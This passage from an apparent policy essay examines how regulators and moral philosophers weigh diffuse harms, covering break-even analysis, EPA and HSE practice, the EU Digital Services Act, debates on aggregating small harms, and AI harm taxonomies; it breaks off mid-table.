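Unlike such a list, break-even analysis shows how much the unpriced items would have to be worth. As the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, explains, the analyst works out how small an unpriced benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. For the cameras, the gap between costs and priced benefits is at least $546 million − $396 million = $150 million a year and at most $620 million − $265 million = $355 million. Officials then have to judge whether sparing those families is worth that much.

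The Department of Justice used the method in 2012 for a rule against sexual abuse in prisons. It expected the rule to cost about $470 million a year and calculated that sparing roughly 1,700 of the more than 200,000 people abused each year would justify that cost, even without counting any benefit to human dignity. Reducing abuse by less than 1 percent seemed easily achievable, so the department didn't have to put a dollar value on dignity.

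The prison example worked because officials could count victims. They could not do the same for a hypothetical rule on AI-made election content that costs $50 million a year. The United States has about 240 million eligible voters, so the rule would break even if the protection were worth 21 cents a year to each of them. But dividing the cost by a whole population makes almost any rule look like a bargain, and the result doesn't measure how much trust the rule would preserve. Break-even analysis helps when people are unsure what a harm is worth, but it helps much less when they are also unsure how much of the harm a rule would prevent.

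### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

As Paoli and Greenfield warned, harms without a price tend to drop out of the total. This problem is now part of a dispute over air pollution, even though regulators had already put a price on its harms. In January 2026, the EPA (2026) announced in its economic analysis of a rule on new gas turbines that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". It will still estimate how many tons of pollution a rule prevents.

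The agency still estimated costs in dollars. It expects the turbine rule to save companies between $33.8 million and $87.0 million through 2032, at the lower of two standard discount rates. The savings come from looser limits for some large, efficient turbines, which will release more nitrogen oxides as a result. The analysis describes the diseases these gases can contribute to, but it does not put a dollar value on the extra pollution, so the pollution cannot be compared with the savings in dollars.

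The EPA argues that its older estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. It objects especially to the shortcut of applying one average health benefit to every ton of pollution, wherever it came from. This objection is fair, because a ton released upwind of a big city usually harms more people than a ton released in a desert. The agency also doubts the estimates for air that already meets its standards.

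Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the agency had published ranges and alternative estimates for decades, and that outside scientific panels repeatedly supported its methods. Hubbell led the EPA team that built its software for these calculations, so he is partly defending his own work. But their strongest point is that costs are uncertain too, and anyone can check that. The turbine savings depend on companies building two to four of the large, efficient models every five years. The agency calls this number uncertain but still puts a dollar value on the savings. Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a wide range, but not to omit one side of the comparison.

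*E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (Joselow, 2026) reported, based on documents, that the agency plans to do the same whenever it regulates industrial emissions of these two pollutants, not only those from turbines. The EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, replied that it "will still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits" (ABC News, 2026). Officials can consider lives without putting a dollar value on them, but experts who spoke to Undark (2026) expect that giving dollar figures only for costs will make weaker rules more likely.

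Pricing the benefits does not always justify a stricter rule, however. The National Law Review reports that in 2026 the EPA repealed tighter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants, again without pricing the health benefits. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that the agency's 2024 estimates for those limits were $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, against $860 million in costs. With every available price included, the limits still needed another $430 million in unpriced benefits to break even.

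In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell co-wrote, put the health benefits lost by repealing greenhouse gas limits on power plants at more than double the EPA's estimated cost savings. The study projects that the repeal and weaker vehicle standards, some of which are still only proposed, will together cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050.

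Regulators are treating harms to liberty differently. *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, a 2025 memorandum from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, encourages agencies to count the freedom that companies and individuals gain when a rule is repealed, even if they can only describe it. It still tells them to use numbers where they can. An official who follows both policies will have dollar figures only for what companies save, and will have to use their own judgment to weigh an unpriced gain in freedom against an unpriced loss of health.

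### Objections to pricing

One objection to cost-benefit analysis is that it can favor the rich. Rich people can pay more than poor people to avoid the same risk, so an agency that used each person's own willingness to pay would value rich lives more highly. American agencies avoid this by using one figure for everyone. But when a rule affects people's money, analysts normally count a dollar the same whoever loses it. A rule can therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if it makes the poor poorer, as long as the rich gain more than the poor lose, and the rich don't have to compensate them.

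The 2023 version of Circular A-4 let agencies correct for this by giving each dollar a weight that depends on income:

weight = (median income / person's income)^1.4

With these weights, a dollar lost by someone on half the median income counts as 2^1.4 ≈ 2.6 dollars. The weights were dropped when the 2003 text was reinstated. The economist Kenkel, who commented on the 2023 draft, expects the dispute over whether to add up dollars or welfare to outlast both versions. Defenders of unweighted dollars say that taxes and benefits are a better way to help poor people than distorting safety rules, but that is a good answer only if the government then changes taxes and benefits.

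Age causes a similar dispute. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value a child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk. It withdrew the policy in February 2026. Its Federal Register notice (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the agency there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. Parents do seem willing to pay more to protect their children than themselves, so an agency that uses a single value for everyone departs from willingness to pay in order to treat people equally.

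Critics also object that the people at risk never consented. A roofer is paid extra for the danger and can look for another job. Someone who lives beside a power plant gets nothing and may be unable to move, yet the agency may use the roofer's wages to price her exposure. Defenders usually reply that the figure measures how much safety is worth, not whether anyone may endanger her, and that no government could wait for the consent of everyone who breathes the air. Both points are true, but neither limits the risk that others may impose on her if the total benefits are large enough.

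A fundamental objection to pricing harms is that some values have no common measure. In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argued that pricing life, health and nature misrepresents why people care about them. Defenders reply that every safety decision implies a price. An agency that refuses to spend $20 million on a guardrail that would save one life has valued that life at less than $20 million, even if nobody wrote the figure down. Officials therefore can't avoid trade-offs, but it doesn't follow that one price is right for every situation or that the agency should be allowed to make every trade.

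### Britain's limits on individual risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces, does set a limit on what one person may have to bear. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), its account of how it makes decisions, divides risks into three regions:

| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in exceptional circumstances |
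| Tolerable | Between that limit and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Usually nothing further |

Prices matter mainly in the middle region, where the operator must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This British test goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine. It requires the operator to take a precaution that costs slightly more than the loss it prevents, whereas Learned Hand's formula for negligence would not.

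HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if a single industrial site is expected to have one more than once in 5,000 years.

This can change the result even when no individual is in great danger. Suppose 1,000 people live around a chemical plant, and a gas leak that happens once in 4,000 years would kill whichever 50 of them were downwind. Each resident's yearly risk is:

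1/4,000 × 50/1,000 = 1/80,000

That is well below the limit of 1 in 10,000, but the accident itself is too likely. A cost-benefit analyst using the American value of a life would price the danger at 50 × 1/4,000 × $14.2 million = $177,500 a year and reject any precaution that cost more. HSE would normally expect the operator to bring the chance of the accident below the limit for such accidents, even if that cost millions.

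Some people find this unfair because a death matters just as much when a person dies alone as when they die in a disaster. HSE gives disasters extra weight because they also provoke a strong public reaction and damage trust in the authorities who allowed them. The criterion therefore protects society from a diffuse harm without putting a price on it, but only when that harm comes with many deaths.

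Limits on individual risk have the opposite weakness to cost-benefit analysis. If a product gave each of 60 million people a 1 in 2 million risk of death each year, it would kill 30 people a year. A regulator who looked only at individual risk would still leave the product alone, because each person's risk would be in the "broadly acceptable" region.

### The EU's duty to assess

Both methods start from deaths, which makes them hard to apply to an election. The European Union's Digital Services Act takes another approach. It applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks fall into four groups:

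- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy and free expression
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.

The companies must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, but the Act does not rank the risks or require companies to convert them into a common unit. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, with particular attention to their effect on fundamental rights. If a large search engine's AI summaries gave voters the wrong election date, the company would have to consider that risk. Outside auditors check the company's work, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

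Platforms published their first assessments in late 2024. A coalition of civil society groups reviewed them in 2025 and found that they focused on what users post, with too little on risks from the design of the services and little data to show that the companies' countermeasures worked. These groups campaign for stricter regulation, but the Commission has made similar complaints.

Enforcement has been most effective when a company skipped a required step. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first submitting a risk assessment. The Commission opened an investigation, and within four months TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards program from the EU. In July 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the online marketplace Temu had relied on general information about its industry instead of examining the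 risks of its own site. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling could harm users' well-being.

It is harder to fault a company that has assessed its risks but given one too little weight, because the Act has no scale for weighing them. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, was for misleading "verified" badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted data, so the Commission did not have to judge whether X had given a risk too little weight.

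The most direct test for elections comes from Romania. In December 2024, its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. Eleven days later, the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok's handling of election risks. The Commission has to prove only that TikTok failed to assess or reduce the risk properly, not that the videos changed the result. Even so, it had not decided that question by the end of 2025.

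## Can many small harms outweigh one grave harm?

If the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million, the American figure, then a billing error that takes one dollar from each of 14.2 million people is as bad as one expected death. Anyone who can't accept that has to explain what is wrong with the calculation. Moral philosophers have argued about such calculations for about fifty years, mostly using invented cases in which the facts are certain and people disagree only about how to weigh the harms.

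### A football match and a crushed hand

The best-known case against adding up small harms comes from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. Equipment has fallen on his arm and mashed his hand, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The match has another hour to run, and his injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, however many people are watching.

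This rests on Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each objection has to come from one person. Jones can object to an hour of electric shocks, while a viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football and can't add other viewers' disappointment to their own. Jones therefore has the strongest objection, however large the audience is.

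Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quoted the example during that year's tournament and said of its appeal to common moral convictions, "I think this one fails". He was partly joking, but the example does raise a serious problem. Broadcasters know that building and repairing transmitters will injure some engineers, and hardly anyone thinks they should stop televising football. If the viewers' enjoyment can justify those injuries, it is unclear why it can't justify leaving Jones for an hour.

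### From headaches to a death in small steps

Norcross argues that some number of mild headaches is worse than a death. Enough headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, and enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. The same holds for increasingly severe injuries, until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive (whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), enough headaches must be worse than a death.

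In a shorter version, a million broken legs are worse than one death, and ten billion mild headaches are worse than a million broken legs. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, so nobody will have to choose between one death and one headache each for ten billion people. But small harms can recur. A service that annoys a billion users once a day causes ten billion annoyances in ten days.

One way to resist the argument is to deny a link in the chain. But someone who says that a death is worse than any number of mutilations must prefer the mutilation of everyone in the universe to a single death. Another is to deny transitivity, as the American philosopher Larry Temkin has suggested. Norcross shows what this would mean for the driver of a runaway trolley who must choose between killing one person, breaking a million people's legs and giving ten billion people headaches. If the death is better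 than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, the driver will do wrong whatever he chooses.

Norcross also thinks most people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, yet few people believe the government is obliged to impose one. The best reply is that most drivers get the convenience as well as the risk, so a higher limit may be in each driver's own interest. Jones gets nothing comparable from the match. Norcross answers that some victims of higher limits are children or pedestrians, and that others die from the extra pollution without going near a car. This is true, but it could equally be a reason to think current speed limits treat those people unfairly.

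### Should the numbers count at all?

The most radical objection to aggregation is that even five deaths are not worse than one. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a supply of a life-saving drug. One person needs all of it to survive, while five others need a fifth each. If all six are strangers to him, Taurek would flip a coin to give each person a 50 percent chance. He would do the same if the drug could save fifty people instead of five.

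Suppose the drug belonged to David. Taurek thinks David could keep it without wronging anyone, and that if someone told him the five deaths would be worse, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. Taurek concludes that "suffering is not additive in this way".

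Taurek assumes that if David may save himself, a bystander may save David too. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examines this step through a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Most people would let the second stranger keep his arm, even at the cost of the first stranger's life. By Taurek's reasoning, a bystander could also save the arm and let the first stranger die, and Taurek accepts this. But the owner would lose his own arm by saving the life, whereas the bystander loses nothing either way.

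The rescuer has five people to consider, each with as much reason to want the drug as David has, even though nobody experiences the total of five deaths. Scanlon rejects adding up viewers' disappointments, but he also rejects the coin toss because it does not give each person's claim the same force. The odds stay the same when a second, third and fourth person join the first on one side, so their claims make no difference.

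The usual argument for saving the five assumes that their good adds up to a greater good, and that the rescuer must do the most good. Henning points out that critics can attack either assumption. Taurek denies that there is a greater good. Scanlon seems to allow that there may be one in some sense, but denies that people must always bring it about. The German court that struck down the Aviation Security Act also declined to compare numbers, but it was deciding whom the state may kill, whereas Taurek asks whom to rescue.

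### Counting only claims that come close

Many people want to count the five strangers but not the headaches. Limited aggregation is the view that small harms may be added up only if each is close enough in severity to the large one. In an example from the American philosopher Frances Kamm, a rescuer can save either of two people from death, and saving the second would also prevent a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat is too slight a harm to settle who lives.

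Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a procedure. A person's claim to be helped is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would be without help. The decision-maker drops every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest competing claim, adds up the rest according to their strength, and satisfies the set of claims with the larger total.

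The procedure needs a test of which claims are too weak to count. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks whether a person could decently put their own claim ahead of the strongest competing one. Someone about to become paraplegic may use their own medicine to prevent it even if a stranger dies as a result, but someone with a headache may not use theirs to cure it. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, while no number of headaches can.

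In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, 63.9 percent gave this pair of answers. Another 31.2 percent would have saved the life in both cases, and 4.1 percent thought that enough headaches or enough paraplegias could outweigh it. Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably does not even represent typical philosophers, since people interested in the question were more likely to respond.

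Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, found serious trouble in the view when the people on one side have different claims. In his examples, ten severe impairments outweigh a death and ten mild impairments outweigh a severe one, but a mild impairment is too slight to count against a death. Suppose that preventing a death has a strength of 100, a severe impairment 10.1 and a mild one 1.1. Then:

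10 severe impairments = 10 × 10.1 = 101

100 mild impairments = 100 × 1.1 = 110

A rescuer should prevent ten severe impairments rather than one death (101 against 100), and 100 mild impairments rather than ten severe ones (110 against 101). But if the choice is between the death and the 100 mild impairments, the rescuer should prevent the death, because the mild claims don't count against it, even if there are a billion of them.

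These verdicts form a cycle, which is how the chain from headaches to deaths creates a problem for limited aggregation. If all three options are available, the rescuer should prevent the severe impairments. If the option of preventing the death then disappears, the rescuer should switch to preventing the mild ones. Kamm and Voorhoeve accept this because they think it would be disrespectful to let someone die in order to prevent mild impairments, but not in order to prevent severe ones. Tomlin finds such replies convincing, so he looked for a different kind of case.

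In his best example, a lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment. Their ethics adviser tells them to go to the 100. When they learn that one more person with the 100 is dying, the adviser tells them to go to the ten instead. Mild impairments no longer count next to a death, so finding the dying person has lowered the larger group's total from 110 to 100, below the other group's 101.

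The adviser could avoid this by comparing each claim only with the claims on the other side. But suppose one side has a dying person and one person facing mild impairment, and the other has ten people facing severe impairment and a billion facing mild impairment. The single mild claim counts because it is compared with severe impairments, so the first side scores 100 + 1.1 = 101.1. The billion mild claims do not count because they are compared with a death, so the second side scores only 101. The first side wins because of one person's mild impairment, even though the mild impairments of a billion people on the other side are not counted.

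A softer rule would discount weak claims instead of dropping them. If mild impairments counted for a tenth of their usual strength whenever a life was at stake, the lifeboat would stay on course, because 100 + 11 is more than 101. But 1,000 mild impairments would then score 110 and outweigh a death, the kind of result limited aggregation was meant to prevent. In *The relevance view*, Mann defends limited aggregation against Tomlin, so the dispute is still open.

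Even with these problems, Voorhoeve's test separates some cases that cost-benefit analysis treats alike. Nobody could decently put the return of one dollar ahead of a stranger's life, so the billing error would not count against a death at all. But if the choice is between preventing the leak of 10,000 home addresses and preventing one broken wrist, someone hiding from a violent man could reasonably put keeping her address private ahead of a stranger's wrist. Her claim therefore counts, and so do those of others in her position.

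### What if the death is only a risk?

Lexical priority ranks one death above any number of headaches, so there is no need to add the headaches up. The rule is less clear when outcomes are uncertain, as they usually are. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith gives the example of driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, with a 1 in 10 million chance that the drive will kill someone. If any chance of a death outranks every headache, the driver must stay at home, even if the painkillers would relieve a whole city.

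Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that there is no good place to draw the line. If every possible death counts, almost everything becomes forbidden, because almost every act has some chance of killing someone. If only certain deaths count, the priority never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is a threshold, such as a 1 percent chance. But two acts that each carry a separate 0.9 percent chance of causing a death are then permissible one at a time, while together they exceed the limit:

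1 − 0.991 × 0.991 ≈ 1.8 percent

Many people believe that the state must never knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever the benefits. Even if courts demanded near certainty in each trial, they would still convict some innocent people over millions of trials. If this rule applies to the whole series of trials, the state has to close its courts, but if it applies to each jury separately, the state can keep punishing innocent people in large numbers, as long as each conviction is careful enough.

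Part of the difficulty comes from treating a death as infinitely bad. Smith imagines a doctor who must choose between three drugs, one with a 20 percent chance of killing the patient, one with a 1 percent chance and one with a tiny chance. Any fraction of infinity is still infinite, so all three drugs count as equally bad. Smith proposes scoring deaths and headaches separately and comparing headaches only when the options tie on deaths. The doctor then chooses the safest drug, but the driver must still stay at home, since even a tiny risk of death breaks the tie.

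Smith therefore lets people ignore risks below some threshold, such as 1 in 5 million. This permits the drive, but it also seems to permit handing the friend one pill from a pile of ten million identical ones, of which one is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. The result can also depend on how someone divides up the possibilities, an objection Barrington (2022) raises in *Deontological decision theory* against ignoring small probabilities in general. If the driver lists the outcome for each pill separately, every outcome has a 1 in 10 million chance, so under the rule she would ignore them all.

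Smith's answer is to ignore abnormal outcomes, whatever their probability. A fatal crash on a short drive would mean that something had gone wrong, whereas picking the poisoned pill would need no special explanation. This rule may suit one driver making one trip, but it is much less suitable for a company that knows its customers will make 10 million such trips, because the company should expect about one death.

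Huemer prefers to give a death a very large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability. This has a surprising consequence for the drive to the pharmacy. Someone who will accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a death to relieve one headache is treating a death as no worse than ten million headaches:

10,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 1

Few drivers have ever done this calculation, and many would reject the trade-off if they saw it written down. They might then decide that the drive is wrong, or that choices about tiny risks are a poor guide to what they value.

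A finite weight can still give grave injuries a strong priority. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating argues that serious physical harm deserves more precaution than a cost-benefit test requires, because it takes away people's ability to pursue most of their other aims. Feinberg gives a similar reason for caring about welfare interests. Keating's argument could support a rule like Britain's, which requires operators to take a safety precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

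Even with finite weights, a tiny risk of enormous harm can dominate a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats this as a problem for nearly every moral theory. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, so an assessor who invents enough remote disasters can make any ordinary harm look minor.

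### Harms too small to notice

Some harms are so small that nobody can feel them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but is in agony by the end of the day. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer just as much as before, yet each torturer can say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse.

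Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" were acting as wrongly as before. Someone who believes in aggregation can say that each torturer adds a thousandth of the agony to each of a thousand victims, which adds up to one full agony. Taurek could not accept that sum, because no victim feels it. Parfit offered another explanation, that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

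The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) that Parfit's case is impossible as described. If a victim feels fine at the start and is in agony at the end, some press must have made a noticeable difference. A torturer cannot know that his press wasn't the one that did, so he risks causing real harm. Norcross uses similar reasoning about a man who earns $10,000 each time he turns up a pain machine by one imperceptible step. If the man compares each setting with zero and says whether they feel the same, there must be a first setting at which he doesn't say "yes".

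In a reply to Kagan the same year, Julia Nefsky argued that a victim may change her answer without any change in how the pain feels. Similarly, someone watching a man lose his hair may at some point start calling him bald, though no single hair made him so. Nefsky also denied that the risk of making a difference always gives a person enough reason to stop. That depends on how likely the difference is and how much harm it would do, and the chance may sometimes be very small.

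Nefsky's point about bald men seems right to me as far as it goes, but it doesn't help the torturers much.

The torturers know what a thousand presses do and that the others are pressing too. The dispute also matters less when one organization controls all the contributions. A company whose system sends a million manipulative messages resembles the torturer who turns one victim's switch a thousand times. It can't excuse the total harm by pointing out that no single message had a noticeable effect. Parfit's explanation is needed when many companies each send a few such messages.

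### Named victims and statistical ones

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will send money to save a sick girl they have read about, but will hardly react to news that a tax cut will weaken hospitals and cause a few more deaths. The girl is an identified life, while the future patients are statistical lives because nobody can say which of them will die.

Norcross thinks this difference explains people's feelings but has no moral importance. Suppose accidents have killed almost everyone in New York, and the governor wants the few survivors dead. He could have soldiers record their names and shoot them, or he could drop a hydrogen bomb so that nobody ever learns who they were. Not knowing the victims' names does not make the bombing better.

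Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses statistical lives to build a shorter route from headaches to a death. Suppose that five million people each face a one in a million risk of dying. The expected number of deaths is:

5,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 5

He argues that one death is better than that. Each of the five million would also be better off taking the risk than having a moderate headache for 24 hours. So one death is better than five million such headaches.

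A critic can reject the claim that one certain death is better than the five million risks. According to Tomlin, the philosopher Michael Otsuka uses Kamm's principle to argue against adding up many people's complaints about a low risk of death when one person is certain to suffer serious harm. Before anyone dies, the person facing certain death has a very strong complaint, while each of the five million has only a slight one.

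But about five of the five million will die, and each will lose as much as the identified person would have. Huemer uses an example to show how badly things can go if only the risk to each individual matters. Suppose a soldier may not impose more than a 10 percent risk of death on any innocent person. He can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being innocent, or by letting a computer choose one of ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroying it. Under this limit, he may not shoot the man but may destroy the city, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10 percent.

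The number of expected deaths has to count, even when nobody knows who will die. A taxonomy can still give some extra weight to a large risk that one person bears alone. If a factory can expose either one worker to a 50 percent chance of death or 500 workers to a 0.1 percent chance each, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 in both cases, but the lone worker can reasonably object that the danger was not shared.

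### What an institution protects

People rely on courts and elections to protect them from grave harms, and someone who loses that protection may lose far more than a little trust. If we treat damage to these institutions as a tiny loss for each of millions of people, like the billing error, limited aggregation would give it no weight whenever a life was at stake.

Suppose a country of 50 million people charges 20,000 innocent people with serious crimes each year. Independent judges acquit 95 percent of them, so 1,000 go to prison. If the government then bullies the judges until they acquit only 80 percent, 4,000 go to prison. Most citizens notice nothing, though a survey might find that they trust the courts slightly less. Adding up those slight losses of trust would leave out the 3,000 additional people in prison. On almost any view, their claims are strong enough to be weighed against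 a death.

John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he called security "the most vital of all interests" because people depend on it to enjoy anything else for more than a moment. In *Basic Rights* (1980), the American philosopher Henry Shue argued that having a right means having social guarantees against common threats. On that view, a person whose courts no longer work has already lost something, even if nobody has accused her of a crime.

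This also gives institutions a place in Scanlon's theory. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé, 2019) explains that the theory considers only what bears on individuals and leaves out impersonal values such as natural beauty. So a defendant who needs an honest judge has a very strong objection when the courts are harmed, while someone who simply admires the courts has none that counts.

Elections can protect people from grave harm too. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because leaders who face voters and journalists have good reason to prevent one. Critics cite Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 as possible exceptions. Even if they are, the pattern suggests that an election has much more value than the satisfaction each voter gets from taking part.

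The argument requires evidence that the damage weakens the protection, because institutions can often absorb much of it. An appeals court may correct a bullied judge's verdicts, and a newspaper may expose him. The damage may then do little harm until the appeals court also fails, and a great deal afterward, so dividing the total evenly among the individual acts can be misleading. An assessor who counts the 3,000 prisoners must also avoid counting the same loss again as damage to the courts.

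The chatbot that gives some users the wrong election date is a difficult case for this reason. If a few thousand people miss a vote, they have lost something important, but officials still have to fear losing the next election. If the error keeps most of one region's voters at home, people there may lose their main defense against a government that neglects or mistreats them.

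## How do AI harm taxonomies sort and score harms?

Researchers use news stories, court records and academic papers to find out who gets hurt by AI and how badly, then sort the harms into taxonomies. These taxonomies differ in which kinds of harm they name, who can suffer them and whether they rank the harms. Nearly all include diffuse social harms alongside injuries and lost money. Few rank the harms, and the rankings that exist depend heavily on assumptions made beforehand.

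### Which harms the lists name

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy written for AIAAIC, a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. It has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms. More than 25 volunteers wrote it, drawing on earlier taxonomies, human rights charters and comments from outside experts. They tested their drafts by tagging real cases, and revised the definitions where people tagged the same case differently. Nine rounds of testing in early 2024 produced more than 1,000 tags for 39 incidents.

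Uuk and colleagues searched three databases for academic literature on the systemic risks of AI and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents to check thoroughly and 86 for the final review. From a quick first reading of these, they drew up 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk, such as biased training data and races between developers.

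*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) starts from moral philosophy. It lists 66 harms in 11 categories and uses 11 ethical theories to justify including them.

Hoffmann and Frase (2023) based CSET's framework, described in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, on a year of annotating about 100 incidents. They expect each user to adapt it by adding categories and definitions.

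| Scheme | Kinds of harm | Who can suffer harm | Does it rank them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues (AIAAIC) | Autonomy; physical; psychological; reputational; financial and business; human rights and civil liberties; societal and cultural; political and economic; environmental | Individuals, groups, organizations, society, the environment | No |
| Uuk and colleagues | Control; democracy; discrimination; economy; environment; fundamental rights; governance; harms to non-humans; information; irreversible change; power; security; warfare | Whole societies and economies; animals; AI systems, if they can suffer | No |
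| Hoffmann and Frase (CSET) | Tangible: physical health, money, property, infrastructure, environment. Intangible: detrimental content, bias, rights, democratic norms, privacy | Any person, place or thing | No |
| Khan and Prithula (Kent State) | Six categories for individuals, such as physical, psychological and financial harm; five for everything else, such as ecological and political harm | People, institutions, other living things, ecosystems, machines, abstractions such as democratic norms | Only by how irreversible they are |

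Some of these categories combine harms that the law treats differently. AIAAIC's "physical" type, for example, covers both injuries to people and damage to property. Other categories overlap. In the list by Uuk and colleagues, "irreversible change" is a feature that many harms can have, and "governance" covers failures to regulate AI, which are more a cause of harm than a kind of harm. An analyst who adds up such categories can easily count one event several times.

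Abercrombie and colleagues also compared nine taxonomies, including their own. Eight cover political and economic harm, seven cover physical harm and only four cover damage to reputation. Most of the taxonomies include diffuse harms, but problems arise when people try to count or score them.

### Tangible and intangible harm

CSET's framework divides all harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm or an emptied bank account, is material, so an outsider can observe it, verify it afterwards and judge with certainty whether it happened. Nobody can directly observe intangible harm, even if its cause and effects are visible. A bystander may see a small child cry at a violent YouTube video, but the video could also harm a child who doesn't cry.

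Hoffmann and Frase separated tangible from intangible harms because annotators agreed more often about tangible ones, and most consistently about deaths. In one case of possible intangible harm, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. This may have been only a nuisance, or it may have distressed the referee and the fans.

CSET's framework separates tangible from intangible harms by how easy they are to verify, rather than by how serious they are. CSET applied it to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories and other reports about AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. Its annotators count any injury as tangible, even scraped skin. Deepfake pornography counts as intangible because it damages the victim's reputation and mental health, even though few people would consider scraped skin the more serious harm.

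CSET's division between tangible and intangible harms also doesn't match the order that tort law uses. Courts are more reluctant to compensate pure economic loss than a broken arm or a broken window, but CSET counts all three as tangible because all three are easy to check. The Principles of European Tort Law place human dignity in their top class, but an attack on it would usually be intangible under CSET's division.

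To record a tangible harm, CSET's annotators need a specific victim who is identifiable in principle, such as a misdiagnosed patient, but for an intangible harm they only need to be able to describe the group harmed. For example, Google's advertising system once showed ads for criminal record checks more often when people searched for names common among Black Americans. Annotators can record that as a harm without finding anyone who lost a job because of it. Diffuse harms meet this standard much more easily than they meet the rules on who may sue in an American federal court.

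For tangible harms, annotators also distinguish actual harm from possible harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, they record a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, they record a near miss, and if the street is empty, they record a harm that could plausibly happen in future. They don't make this distinction for intangible harms because the reports often lack the necessary detail. A count of discrimination cases can therefore include both people who suffered discrimination and people who only might have.

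Hoffmann and Frase left severity and breadth to future work. Until someone adds them, an analyst who prefers data on tangible harms because it is cleaner will unintentionally rank minor injuries, such as scraped knees, above most rights harms.

### Whose harm counts most

Khan and Prithula's list of possible victims is unusually long. It includes the dead, whose reputations others can damage, as well as companies, forests and software. They then describe which victims each of their 11 ethical theories gives the most weight. Seven of the entries are:

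| Ethical theory | Victims with the most weight |
|---|---|
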